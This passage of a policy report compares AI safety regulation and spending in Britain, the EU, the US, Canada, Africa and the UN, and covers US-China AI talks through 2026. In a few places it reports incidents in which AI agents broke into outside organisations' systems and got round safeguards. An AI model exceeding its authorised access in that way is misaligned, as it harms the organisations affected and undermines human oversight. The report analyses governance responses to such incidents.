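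The amendments strengthened enforcement in one respect. The AI Office now has sole authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot or an agent. It can inspect offices in the EU, order a company to keep documents, and charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income for each day it refuses to cooperate. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is about €2.7 million a day. The amended Act also requires that the office have adequate resources, but only within the normal EU budget process.

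The delays mostly affect people in Europe who might suffer discrimination or injury from a faulty product. A government that cared only about its own citizens would not obviously postpone those protections while keeping the ones against worldwide disaster. Part of the explanation is that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI. The rules for frontier models didn't depend on those standards, because the code already existed.

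Cost may also have played a part. The high-risk rules burden thousands of European companies, including small ones, while the systemic-risk duties fall on a few very large developers, most of them American. Keeping those duties protected Europeans at little cost to European business. The main exception, Mistral, had already signed the code.

By contrast, Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates and finds the amendments "more cosmetic than real", because the EU postponed demanding rules for high-risk systems without fixing them. This view is hard to reconcile with the fear that the EU was dismantling its law, though ministers could still use the extra time to weaken the rules.

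### The first test of the EU's powers

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the systemic-risk duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions AI acting outside human control among the risks that had recently drawn public attention. The office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as its lead scientific adviser, and it could call on a panel of 60 independent experts.

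The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes Regnier's reminder that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", and notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

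In October Virkkunen disclosed that the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to an OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient. British officials could only have made another voluntary request.

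It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, and Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about its scope. The companies can argue that it does not cover them, because the Act generally excludes research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and the OpenAI agents were working with an unreleased model. The Commission can reply that the duty to reduce systemic risk includes risks from development. If the companies' reading prevails, a model could do serious damage from inside a laboratory before most of the EU's rules applied to it. The British committee's complaint about weak controls before release would then apply to the EU as well.

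### Expertise in one place, legal force in the other

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests a frontier model | AISI, if the company agrees | The company, normally with outside evaluators; the AI Office can demand access |
| Legal duty to assess catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Duty to report serious incidents | No; under consideration | Yes |
| Power over release | None specific to frontier AI | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |
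| Penalty | None specific to frontier AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

Each arrangement has a weakness the other could help with. AISI has spent three years learning how to test models for dangerous abilities, and companies have let its scientists see models before release. The AI Office has the legal powers, but it has to judge companies' safety reports when the methods are new and most of the experts work for the companies. If it can't tell a careful assessment from a superficial one, requiring one won't do much.

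The EU's market power also has limits. Suppose the Commission blocks the model from the invented example, with its 3% chance of a worldwide disaster. If the company keeps selling it elsewhere, Europeans lose their share of the gains and still bear their share of the expected loss. The block makes them safer only if the company fixes the model for everyone to keep its European customers. That is quite plausible if the fix is a safeguard, since running two versions of a model is a nuisance, but much less likely if complying would mean giving up the model altogether.

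Britain and the EU differ less in what they offer other countries than their laws suggest. A foreign government can read AISI's research and copy the EU's Act or its code, but no other major power has promised Britain or the EU that it will apply the same limits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to seek a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

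### Did the turn to growth weaken safety?

Critics of the turn to growth can point to decisions as well as slogans. Britain put off its frontier AI bill and removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI by 12 to 16 months. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The withdrawal bears directly on the externality, because liability is a standard remedy for it.

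Britain and the European Union cut other parts of their AI policy but kept the core that addresses catastrophic risk. Britain's AISI continued testing AI models for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU kept every systemic-risk duty, and its enforcement powers began on the planned date even as it was simplifying its rules. The liability proposal it dropped had never been law, and was aimed more at everyday harm than at disasters too large for any company to pay for.

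The reply is mostly right about the EU. Its leaders talk about a race, but the Commission has more power over frontier developers now than when that talk began. It remains doubtful whether the Commission will use that power. Recalling a popular American model would annoy European customers and the US government, and the Commission has promised growth, so it will be reluctant to order a recall on uncertain evidence.

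Britain's case is weaker. It kept its scientists but shelved the bill that was meant to guarantee them access to companies' models, and the abilities they measure have grown quickly since. A company can still decide it has no time for AISI's tests, and is most likely to do so when a rival is about to release a better model.

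## Do countries without leading AI companies give shared risk more weight?

The externality argument implies that countries without leading AI companies will give shared risk more weight than countries that have them. In the invented example, the home government approved a dangerous model because most of the gains but few of the losses fell at home. A country that received 1% of the gains and bore 3% of the losses would weigh a gain of 1 against an expected loss of 4.5, and would want the model stopped. It would accept at most about a 0.7% chance of disaster, compared with 14% for the home government.

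Their national strategies mostly don't. Their diplomacy has come closer to the prediction, but only since September 2026.

### What African governments wrote

The most direct test comes from Africa, which produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, by Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan, examines the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026. It rates each strategy's tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and specificity about institutions and enforcement.

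All 14 strategies scored high on development. Nigeria's government ties AI to its ambition of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's wants the country to be Africa's AI hub. Safety scores varied much more.

| Attention to safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium-high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

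Even a high score is weak evidence of attention to catastrophic risk. Iluobe and Selvan separate "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power and AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Almost all the attention to safety went to proximate risks. Kenya's strategy, for example, deals with foreign control of data, lost jobs and the power of online platforms. Morocco's government went further than any other on the risks of advanced AI.

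The scores depend on the judgement of two researchers, Iluobe and Selvan, who want African governments to do more about safety. They report no test of whether other readers would agree. Some scores also look odd. For example, Ethiopia's strategy gets medium-high for safety, yet Iluobe and Selvan list Ethiopia among the countries that focus on adoption, and its speeches scored low. Engineered pandemics don't clearly fit either of their categories, so a strategy could mention them without affecting the result much.

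The main finding probably holds despite these problems, because development scored high everywhere. It may even make the continent look better than it is, since most African countries have no AI strategy at all. Contrary to the prediction, these governments wrote less about catastrophic risk than the White House did in its 2025 Action Plan, which at least called for tests of whether models could help with weapons.

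### India, South Korea, Japan and Canada

These four countries have larger technology industries and want to build their own models, so they are a weaker test of the question. Only South Korea's text sets duties for the most capable models.

India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, but describe it mainly as a threat to public order in India. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint". The government chose to rely on existing laws and voluntary measures for now.

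Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025 to speed up AI research and adoption. The dangers it mentions are crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. Officials can investigate abuses and advise companies, but the Act sets no fines.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to prepare for safety incidents. According to GCSP, the government identifies these models by computing power, capability and effect on society, with about 10²⁶ operations as a reference point. That is ten times the EU's threshold. The law also covers foreign companies with Korean users, so it reaches the most important developers. However, the maximum fine for ignoring an order to comply is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would not impose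 fines for at least the first year. The law's stated purpose also includes strengthening national competitiveness.

Canada published the first national AI strategy in 2017, mainly to support research and attract talent. A bill that would have put duties on developers lapsed in January 2025. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, then promised less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits. The title of the Norwegian government's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) suggests that Canada also prioritizes "sovereign" technology, meaning technology that a country controls itself.

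### What the United Nations can discuss

Governments' concern about a danger that comes from abroad may be easier to see in the UN General Assembly than in their national strategies. Every country has one vote in the Assembly, and neither the United States nor China has a veto. Its resolutions on AI aren't binding, but they show what most governments are willing to discuss.

| Text or body | Main subject | Is catastrophic risk within its remit? |
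|---|---|---|
| Resolution proposed by the United States, March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development | Not by name, though it encourages testing before deployment |
| Resolution proposed by China, July 2024 | Helping developing countries build AI capacity | No |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Digital cooperation, including the governance of AI | Not by name, but it promised the two bodies below |
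| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Yes |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Seven subjects, from open-source models to human rights | It fits under "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |

Both 2024 resolutions leave out military AI, so they don't address the danger that automated warfare could escalate by accident. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as a platform for all governments and other interested groups, and its mandate leans towards development. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* quotes its aims of helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and closing digital divides.

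The Dialogue's organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before its first meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Nearly all UN members lack a leading AI company, so this is strong evidence against the prediction that such countries give shared risk more weight. The evidence would be even stronger if "safety" covered only catastrophic risk, but it also includes matters such as protecting children.

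The meeting itself took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, reported four areas of agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI's promise for development
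- the divides in computing power, data and skills
- human rights, especially the protection of children
- the need for international cooperation.

None of these mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every UN region, was much blunter in its *Preliminary Report*, published days before the meeting. The report's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. This gap could have catastrophic consequences, according to the summary in Xinhua's *联合国报告呼吁尽快完善人工智能治理* (2026). The panel also described how little of the technology most countries control. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.

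The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. Governments left the panel's main warning out of their conclusions, as they had done with Bengio's earlier reports at the AI summits.

### The change in September 2026

On September 21, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal about frontier models. In the text, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces, they wrote that AI systems had recently got round safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They asked for three things:

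1. Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment, with independent evaluators.
2. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when a model's abilities cross an agreed threshold.

None of the 20 countries is home to a developer comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic, and neither the United States nor China signed. Both facts fit the prediction. Kenya and South Africa signed, and Iluobe and Selvan had already classed both governments' speeches as emphasizing governance more than most. By November 2 about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026).

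But Kenya and South Africa were the only African countries among the original signatories, which did not include India, Japan or South Korea. Countries could also sign the appeal and still pursue growth. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan had all joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chip supply chains, in June. At the meeting where they joined, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI, as Tanner and colleagues report. Slightly fewer countries had signed the appeal by early November.

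The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) found that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. On September 23 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of frontier AI, where the White House's Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The same day, Australia's prime minister, who had signed the appeal, disclosed the OpenAI agent's break-in at Medicare.

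Bengio told the Council that no country could contain these risks alone and asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted common standards and rapid incident reports. Companies and exposed countries asked for some of the same things, although a company that helps write a standard may prefer one it already meets.

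A smaller group went further in November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and said they would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. The companies' signatures make the declaration more useful than one from governments alone. The signatories also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but the value of that promise depends on whether those authorities have strict standards.

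France's support is notable because the statement from its own summit in February 2025 had not mentioned loss of control. Canada's support was also a change of emphasis after Solomon's promises about regulation.

### Why strategies and diplomacy differ

Some suspect that rich countries could use talk of catastrophe to restrict access to AI or to draw attention away from harm already happening. Groups that speak for developing countries complain about unfairness without rejecting safety. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks for "common but differentiated responsibilities". This principle comes from climate agreements, where countries that did more to cause the problem must do more to solve it. Applied to frontier AI, it would put the heaviest duties on the United States and China. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*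 (2026) calls for agreed "red lines", though more to protect human rights and democracy than to prevent disasters.

More than half of the written suggestions to the Dialogue came from Asia and Africa, according to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Most groups other than governments ranked safety first, so people in rich countries are probably not the only ones who care about it. A better reason to distrust the people who write the rules is that, as Iluobe and Selvan note, only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African conditions.

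More urgent needs explain part of the pattern. A minister who has to find money for clinics and electricity may reasonably leave an uncertain disaster to others. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement from an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks first for financing and help with capacity. Immediate harms also have identifiable victims, sometimes politicians who have been deepfaked. But the African scores don't follow wealth. Egypt is richer per head than Ethiopia or Rwanda, yet its strategy scored lower on safety. Japan, which has no comparable shortage of clinics or electricity, still passed a law to promote AI.

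Lack of power over developers explains more. The country in the example at the start of this section would like the dangerous model stopped. If it can't stop it, it faces an expected loss of 4.5 whether or not it uses the model, but using it also brings a gain of 1, for a balance of −3.5 instead of −4.5. A government in this position that took the risk completely seriously would still write a national strategy about adoption, and would raise the danger where it might influence other countries. This fits Kenya, whose strategy promotes development and whose president signed the September appeal. It doesn't explain why governments put capacity-building first even at the UN.

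Countries that only buy AI may also have more influence than they use. FES Geneva, describing a study of eight powers' approaches to extreme risks, reports that experts saw leverage in markets, energy, components and government purchasing. A small country that refused an unsafe model would lose more than the model's developer would, but developers would find it harder to ignore a group of large buyers that all asked for the same test.

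Fear of being left behind probably matters most, because it applies to rich and poor countries alike. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes countries that neither develop nor fully control the technology as choosing between closed American systems and open Chinese ones. An August post from Uppsala University (2026) describes a similar dilemma for mid-sized economies. If they adopt foreign AI, another state could cut off their access, and if they don't, they could fall irreversibly behind, economically and militarily.

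Uppsala University describes a remedy in which these countries pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models together. This would make them less dependent and might give them a say in how companies elsewhere build AI. It would also add another competitor to the race. The countries would receive a larger share of the gains but bear the same share of a worldwide disaster, so they would have less reason to be cautious than they do now.

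## How does spending on safety compare with spending on advantage?

Mid-sized economies that tried to build frontier models together would have to spend heavily on computing power, as richer governments already do. Where figures exist, those governments put far more public money into computing, industry and adoption than into bodies that test AI for dangerous abilities. Safety spending is about 12% of one British package, 2% of a Canadian one and a small fraction of 1% of what the Pentagon wants for AI infrastructure.

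A government can warn of catastrophe without spending anything, so its budget is a useful check on its strategy. But spending on safety overlaps with spending on advantage, because safety researchers use supercomputers too, and a testing body can also help a country compete.

### Canada's C$2.4 billion

Canada's spending is the easiest to compare because the government announced its safety funding and its other AI funding in one package. The Prime Minister presented the package in April 2024 as a way to "secure Canada's AI advantage". ISED, the federal innovation department, lists five parts.

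| Purpose | Amount (C$ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2,000 | 83.3% |
| Regional agencies, for start-ups and adoption | 200 | 8.3% |
| Help for smaller businesses to build and use AI | 100 | 4.2% |
| AI Safety Institute | 50 | 2.1% |
| Support for workers whom AI may affect | 50 | 2.1% |

The parts of Canada's 2024 AI package add up to C$2.4 billion, so the usual figure of 2% for safety is right. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute establishment as part of Budget Bill 2024* gives the institute's C$50 million as a five-year sum, or C$10 million a year on average. The computing money also covers five years, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Federal Budget 2024*, and averages C$400 million a year. The government therefore planned to spend C$40 on computing for every dollar on the institute. Its 2021 budget set aside only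 C$40 million for computing capacity, so computing funding grew fiftyfold in three years.

In its November 2025 budget, the government announced C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing. Only C$125.6 million of this was new, because the government had already set aside the other C$800 million, probably in 2024. Counting only the new money brings the total to about C$2.5 billion and leaves the safety share at 2%, assuming the institute's own funding hasn't changed. Adding the two announcements together counts the C$800 million twice, which gives a total of C$3.3 billion and a safety share of 1.5%.

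### Britain

Britain gives safety a larger share of its AI funding than any other government with comparable figures. The June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, allotted £2 billion to the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that £240 million of this, or 12%, goes to the AI Security Institute (AISI). The rest includes up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit and a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research. Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced about £1 billion for that expansion, roughly four times the institute's funding.

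The 12% is a share of the £2 billion alone, which isn't all of Britain's AI spending. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, has committed £1.6 billion to AI from 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government. If none of that overlaps with the £2 billion, the institute's share falls to about 7%. Some of UKRI's AI work may be safety research, which would raise the total share spent on safety.

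The institute's budget is also shrinking slightly. The technology department, DSIT (2025), plans to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30 to "maintain current operations". At 2% inflation, the final £60 million would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices. The models it tests are improving quickly, as the AI minister's figures on cyber tasks showed. Testers may get more efficient, partly by using AI themselves, but the government has budgeted for a steady workload even though it is growing.

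### The United States

The American testing body, CAISI, has much less money than its British counterpart, AISI. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). AISI's £60 million a year is nearly eight times as much at $1.30 to the pound, although most of the companies whose models they both test are American.

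The administration has asked for more money for CAISI even though it would cut the overall budget of NIST, the standards agency that houses it. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation, sets out a rise for CAISI from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. NIST's budget would fall from $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding projects that members of Congress had picked themselves.

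How small its budget looks depends on the programme next to it.

| Programme | Amount | CAISI's budget | CAISI as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research, 2026 request | $2.8 billion | $10 million (2026) | 0.4% |
| Energy Department's AI and quantum office, 2027 request | $1.2 billion | $28 million (2027 request) | 2.3% |
| Genesis Mission, commitments of July 2026 | Over $5 billion | $28 million (2027 request) | Under 0.6% |
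| Pentagon AI infrastructure, 2027 request | $46 billion | $28 million (2027 request) | 0.06% |

The figure in the last row is the most striking and the least certain. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes the $46 billion as an investment in "enduring strategic advantage" that includes government-owned computing centres at home and abroad and portable ones for troops in the field. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and AI supercomputers. This plan probably overlaps with the $46 billion, so the two figures shouldn't be added.

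Congress hasn't approved the money, which is part of a $350 billion military package. On November 12, Mesa (2026) reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that the package had met its biggest obstacles inside the president's own party. House Republicans had proposed only $60 billion for defence. If Congress passed that amount and cut every item by the same proportion, AI infrastructure would get about $7.9 billion, and CAISI's $28 million would equal 0.35% of that.

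The Energy Department's $1.2 billion is also a request. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows that the office had no funding in 2026. The office would oversee the Genesis Mission and support several AI supercomputers.

Part of the Genesis total is existing funding that has been relabelled. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while federal science funding as a whole is due to fall in 2027. The Genesis Mission also includes some safety work. One of the research challenges in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) is to use AI to detect unusual biological threats, trace their source and speed up countermeasures. That would help against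 an engineered pandemic, whoever caused it. Another challenge is to design parts for nuclear weapons faster. The White House gave no separate amount for either challenge.

CAISI's budget is hard to classify for the same reason. Gates and Szakal say the increase is meant to speed up American innovation and promote "America's technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". It would also pay for tests related to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological threats, and for analysis of Chinese models. The stated purpose of the $28 million is advantage, but much of the work staff would do is safety work. The table counts all of it as safety, which overstates the American share of spending on safety.

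A wider definition of safety would make the US share larger. For 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, including $10 million for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The full $55 million would be about 2% of the federal AI research request, similar to Canada's share, but it also pays for much work that isn't about catastrophic risk.

Some members of Congress think CAISI has too little money for its tasks. A House committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

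### The European Union and China

The European figures are the easiest to misuse because most of the headline total is private pledges. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced the €200 billion InvestAI plan at the Paris summit in February 2025. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it, and the EU hoped to add the other €50 billion, partly from existing programmes. A €20 billion fund was to help build very large computing centres.

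The AI Office reportedly started in 2024 with about €46.5 million from existing budgets. That is 0.02% of the headline total, 0.09% of the €50 billion and 0.2% of the computing fund. These percentages are not true safety shares, because the €46.5 million was start-up money, the office promotes European AI as well as enforcing the AI Act, and the Commission probably pays many of the office's staff from its general staff budget. More narrowly, in 2025 the Commission sought outside experts, in contracts worth about €9 million, to help it assess risks such as weapons and loss of control.

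China's government publishes some figures for spending on competitive advantage but no comparable figure for safety. It set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan in May 2024 and an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025. State banks and other state-owned investors supply much of the money in such funds and expect a return, so it isn't ordinary public spending. The central government also budgeted about 398 billion yuan for science and technology in 2025 but gave no separate total for AI.

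The China AI Safety and Development Association has no published budget, and China's internet regulator doesn't disclose what it spends on reviewing models. Chinese state laboratories do safety research, but outsiders can't calculate the total cost. Any percentage for China would be a guess, and the lack of a figure is not evidence that spending is low.

### What a small share can hide

Equal spending on safety and advantage would make little sense. A testing body needs scientists, secure rooms and some computing time, while a large data centre needs many thousands of chips and its own power supply. If a government bought a second data centre, the share of its spending that goes to safety would fall, even though its testers could do as much as before.

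It matters more how much risk another dollar of testing would remove. Suppose better testing cut the chance of disaster in the invented example from 3% to 2%. The world's expected loss would fall by 50 and the home country's by 5. A government that counted only its own people's losses would pay up to 5 for the tests, though they would be worth 50 to the world. Its budget could be sensible for its own citizens but much too small for the world, whatever share of AI spending it made up. No government publishes an estimate of the risk its testing removes, so it is impossible to tell from budgets whether any of these amounts is enough.

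Some safety work happens outside the institutes. In the United States, the National Security Agency writes the secret cyber benchmark, and the military research agency DARPA studies how to control AI systems. The Pentagon has also asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", which sounds more like weapons than safety, but the details are classified. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, has a £59 million programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Adding it to AISI's £240 million would raise the British safety total by about a quarter.

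Public budgets show almost none of the safety work that laws require of companies. If ten developers each spent €20 million a year evaluating their models to comply with the AI Act, that would be €200 million of safety work, and the EU would pay only for the officials who read the results. Britain pays public scientists to do part of what the EU requires companies to do, which is partly why safety's share of public AI spending looks large in Britain and tiny in the EU. The Commission still has to judge the companies' evaluations, so its small budget is a reasonable concern.

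### Has the share changed since 2023?

At the start of 2023, none of these governments had a dedicated body for testing frontier AI. Over the next two years, Britain, the United States, Canada and the EU set up institutes or offices, and the share of spending that went to them rose quickly from zero. Since then, their funding has been mostly flat, while plans for computing have grown.

Britain's safety share has changed least. In spring 2023 the government announced £100 million for the task force that became AISI, and about £900 million for a supercomputer and other AI computing. That made the safety share about 10%, close to the 12% of 2025, though part of the £100 million was meant to build British AI capability. Announcements are also a poor guide to spending. Labour, for example, shelved the supercomputer in 2024 and revived it in 2025.

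The American share spent on safety appears to have risen relative to federal AI research. Congress provided up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in 2024 and the same for its successor, CAISI, in 2026. Federal AI research fell from $3.9 billion in actual spending in 2024 to $2.8 billion in the president's request for 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The testing body's share therefore rose from 0.26% to 0.35%, even though its maximum funding stayed the same. The Council warns that agencies tend to spend more than presidents request, so some of the drop in research spending may never happen. The administration was also still willing to fund its pursuit of dominance in AI, and a year later it requested 16 times as much for military AI infrastructure as it had for all federal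 AI research.

If Congress granted the 2027 requests in full, CAISI's budget would more than double, but its share of federal AI spending would fall sharply. Congress had settled neither figure by late November. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that negotiations were continuing and that the temporary funding law expires on December 11.

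## What have the United States and China agreed about shared risk?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, that officials should discuss AI's risks and benefits, and that each side should be able to warn the other about AI incidents. They had not announced a limit on any model or a duty for any company. Promises between these two countries matter more than most because their companies build most of the world's frontier models, and a government's scientists can do little about a model in a country that won't let them examine it, however much the government spends on testing.

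| Meeting | What the two governments agreed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing beyond holding the talks | Both governments |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A dialogue between the governments on AI | Both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in separate texts |
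| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which treated the talks mainly as a matter of national security and technology governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's foreign ministry led its delegation, with support from the science ministry and the internet regulator. Geopolitechs thinks Beijing saw the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and the two governments issued no joint statement.

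Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the two countries' most precise agreement on AI. It required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

The promise includes no means of inspection, and it doesn't cover the AI systems that advise the person deciding whether to launch. If such a system reported incoming missiles and recommended a launch, a president with six minutes to respond would be formally in control but would have almost no way to check whether the system was right.

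The official talks then lapsed. Xiao Qian of CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in September 2026 that the two governments had held no official talks on AI after Geneva until they revived the dialogue that year.

### Beijing, May 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

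On May 19 China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI, confirming earlier remarks by Bessent (Malay Mail, 2026). Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesperson, did not mention non-state actors. He wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance for the "common welfare of the international community", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had been more direct about safety, calling for a "race to the top" and for checking the brakes before setting off.

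Neither government wants terrorists to have a model that can help with weapons, but a serious version of Bessent's protocol would have to restrict which open-weight models companies may publish. Such restrictions would reduce China's influence abroad and contradict the White House's 2025 Action Plan, which encouraged open-weight models. Neither government has said publicly how it would resolve these conflicts.

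### Washington, September 2026

Plans for the next step were unclear at first. On September 4, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office. A White House official replied that no such meeting was planned for mid-September, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The reported American proposal was for AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that would help stop AI-driven cyberattacks before they spread. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial channel between the countries, had the more ambitious idea of monitoring AI agents' activity in real time.

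The United States and China held talks on AI shortly before Xi's state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on economic and trade issues. Security officials had led the US side in Geneva, but this time Treasury Secretary Bessent discussed AI alongside tariffs. Bessent has more authority than the officials who went to Geneva, but the arrangement also ties AI safety to the state of the trade relationship.

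Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. The White House then published its list of results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) places the American wording alongside that of China's State Council, which matches the foreign ministry's.

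| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
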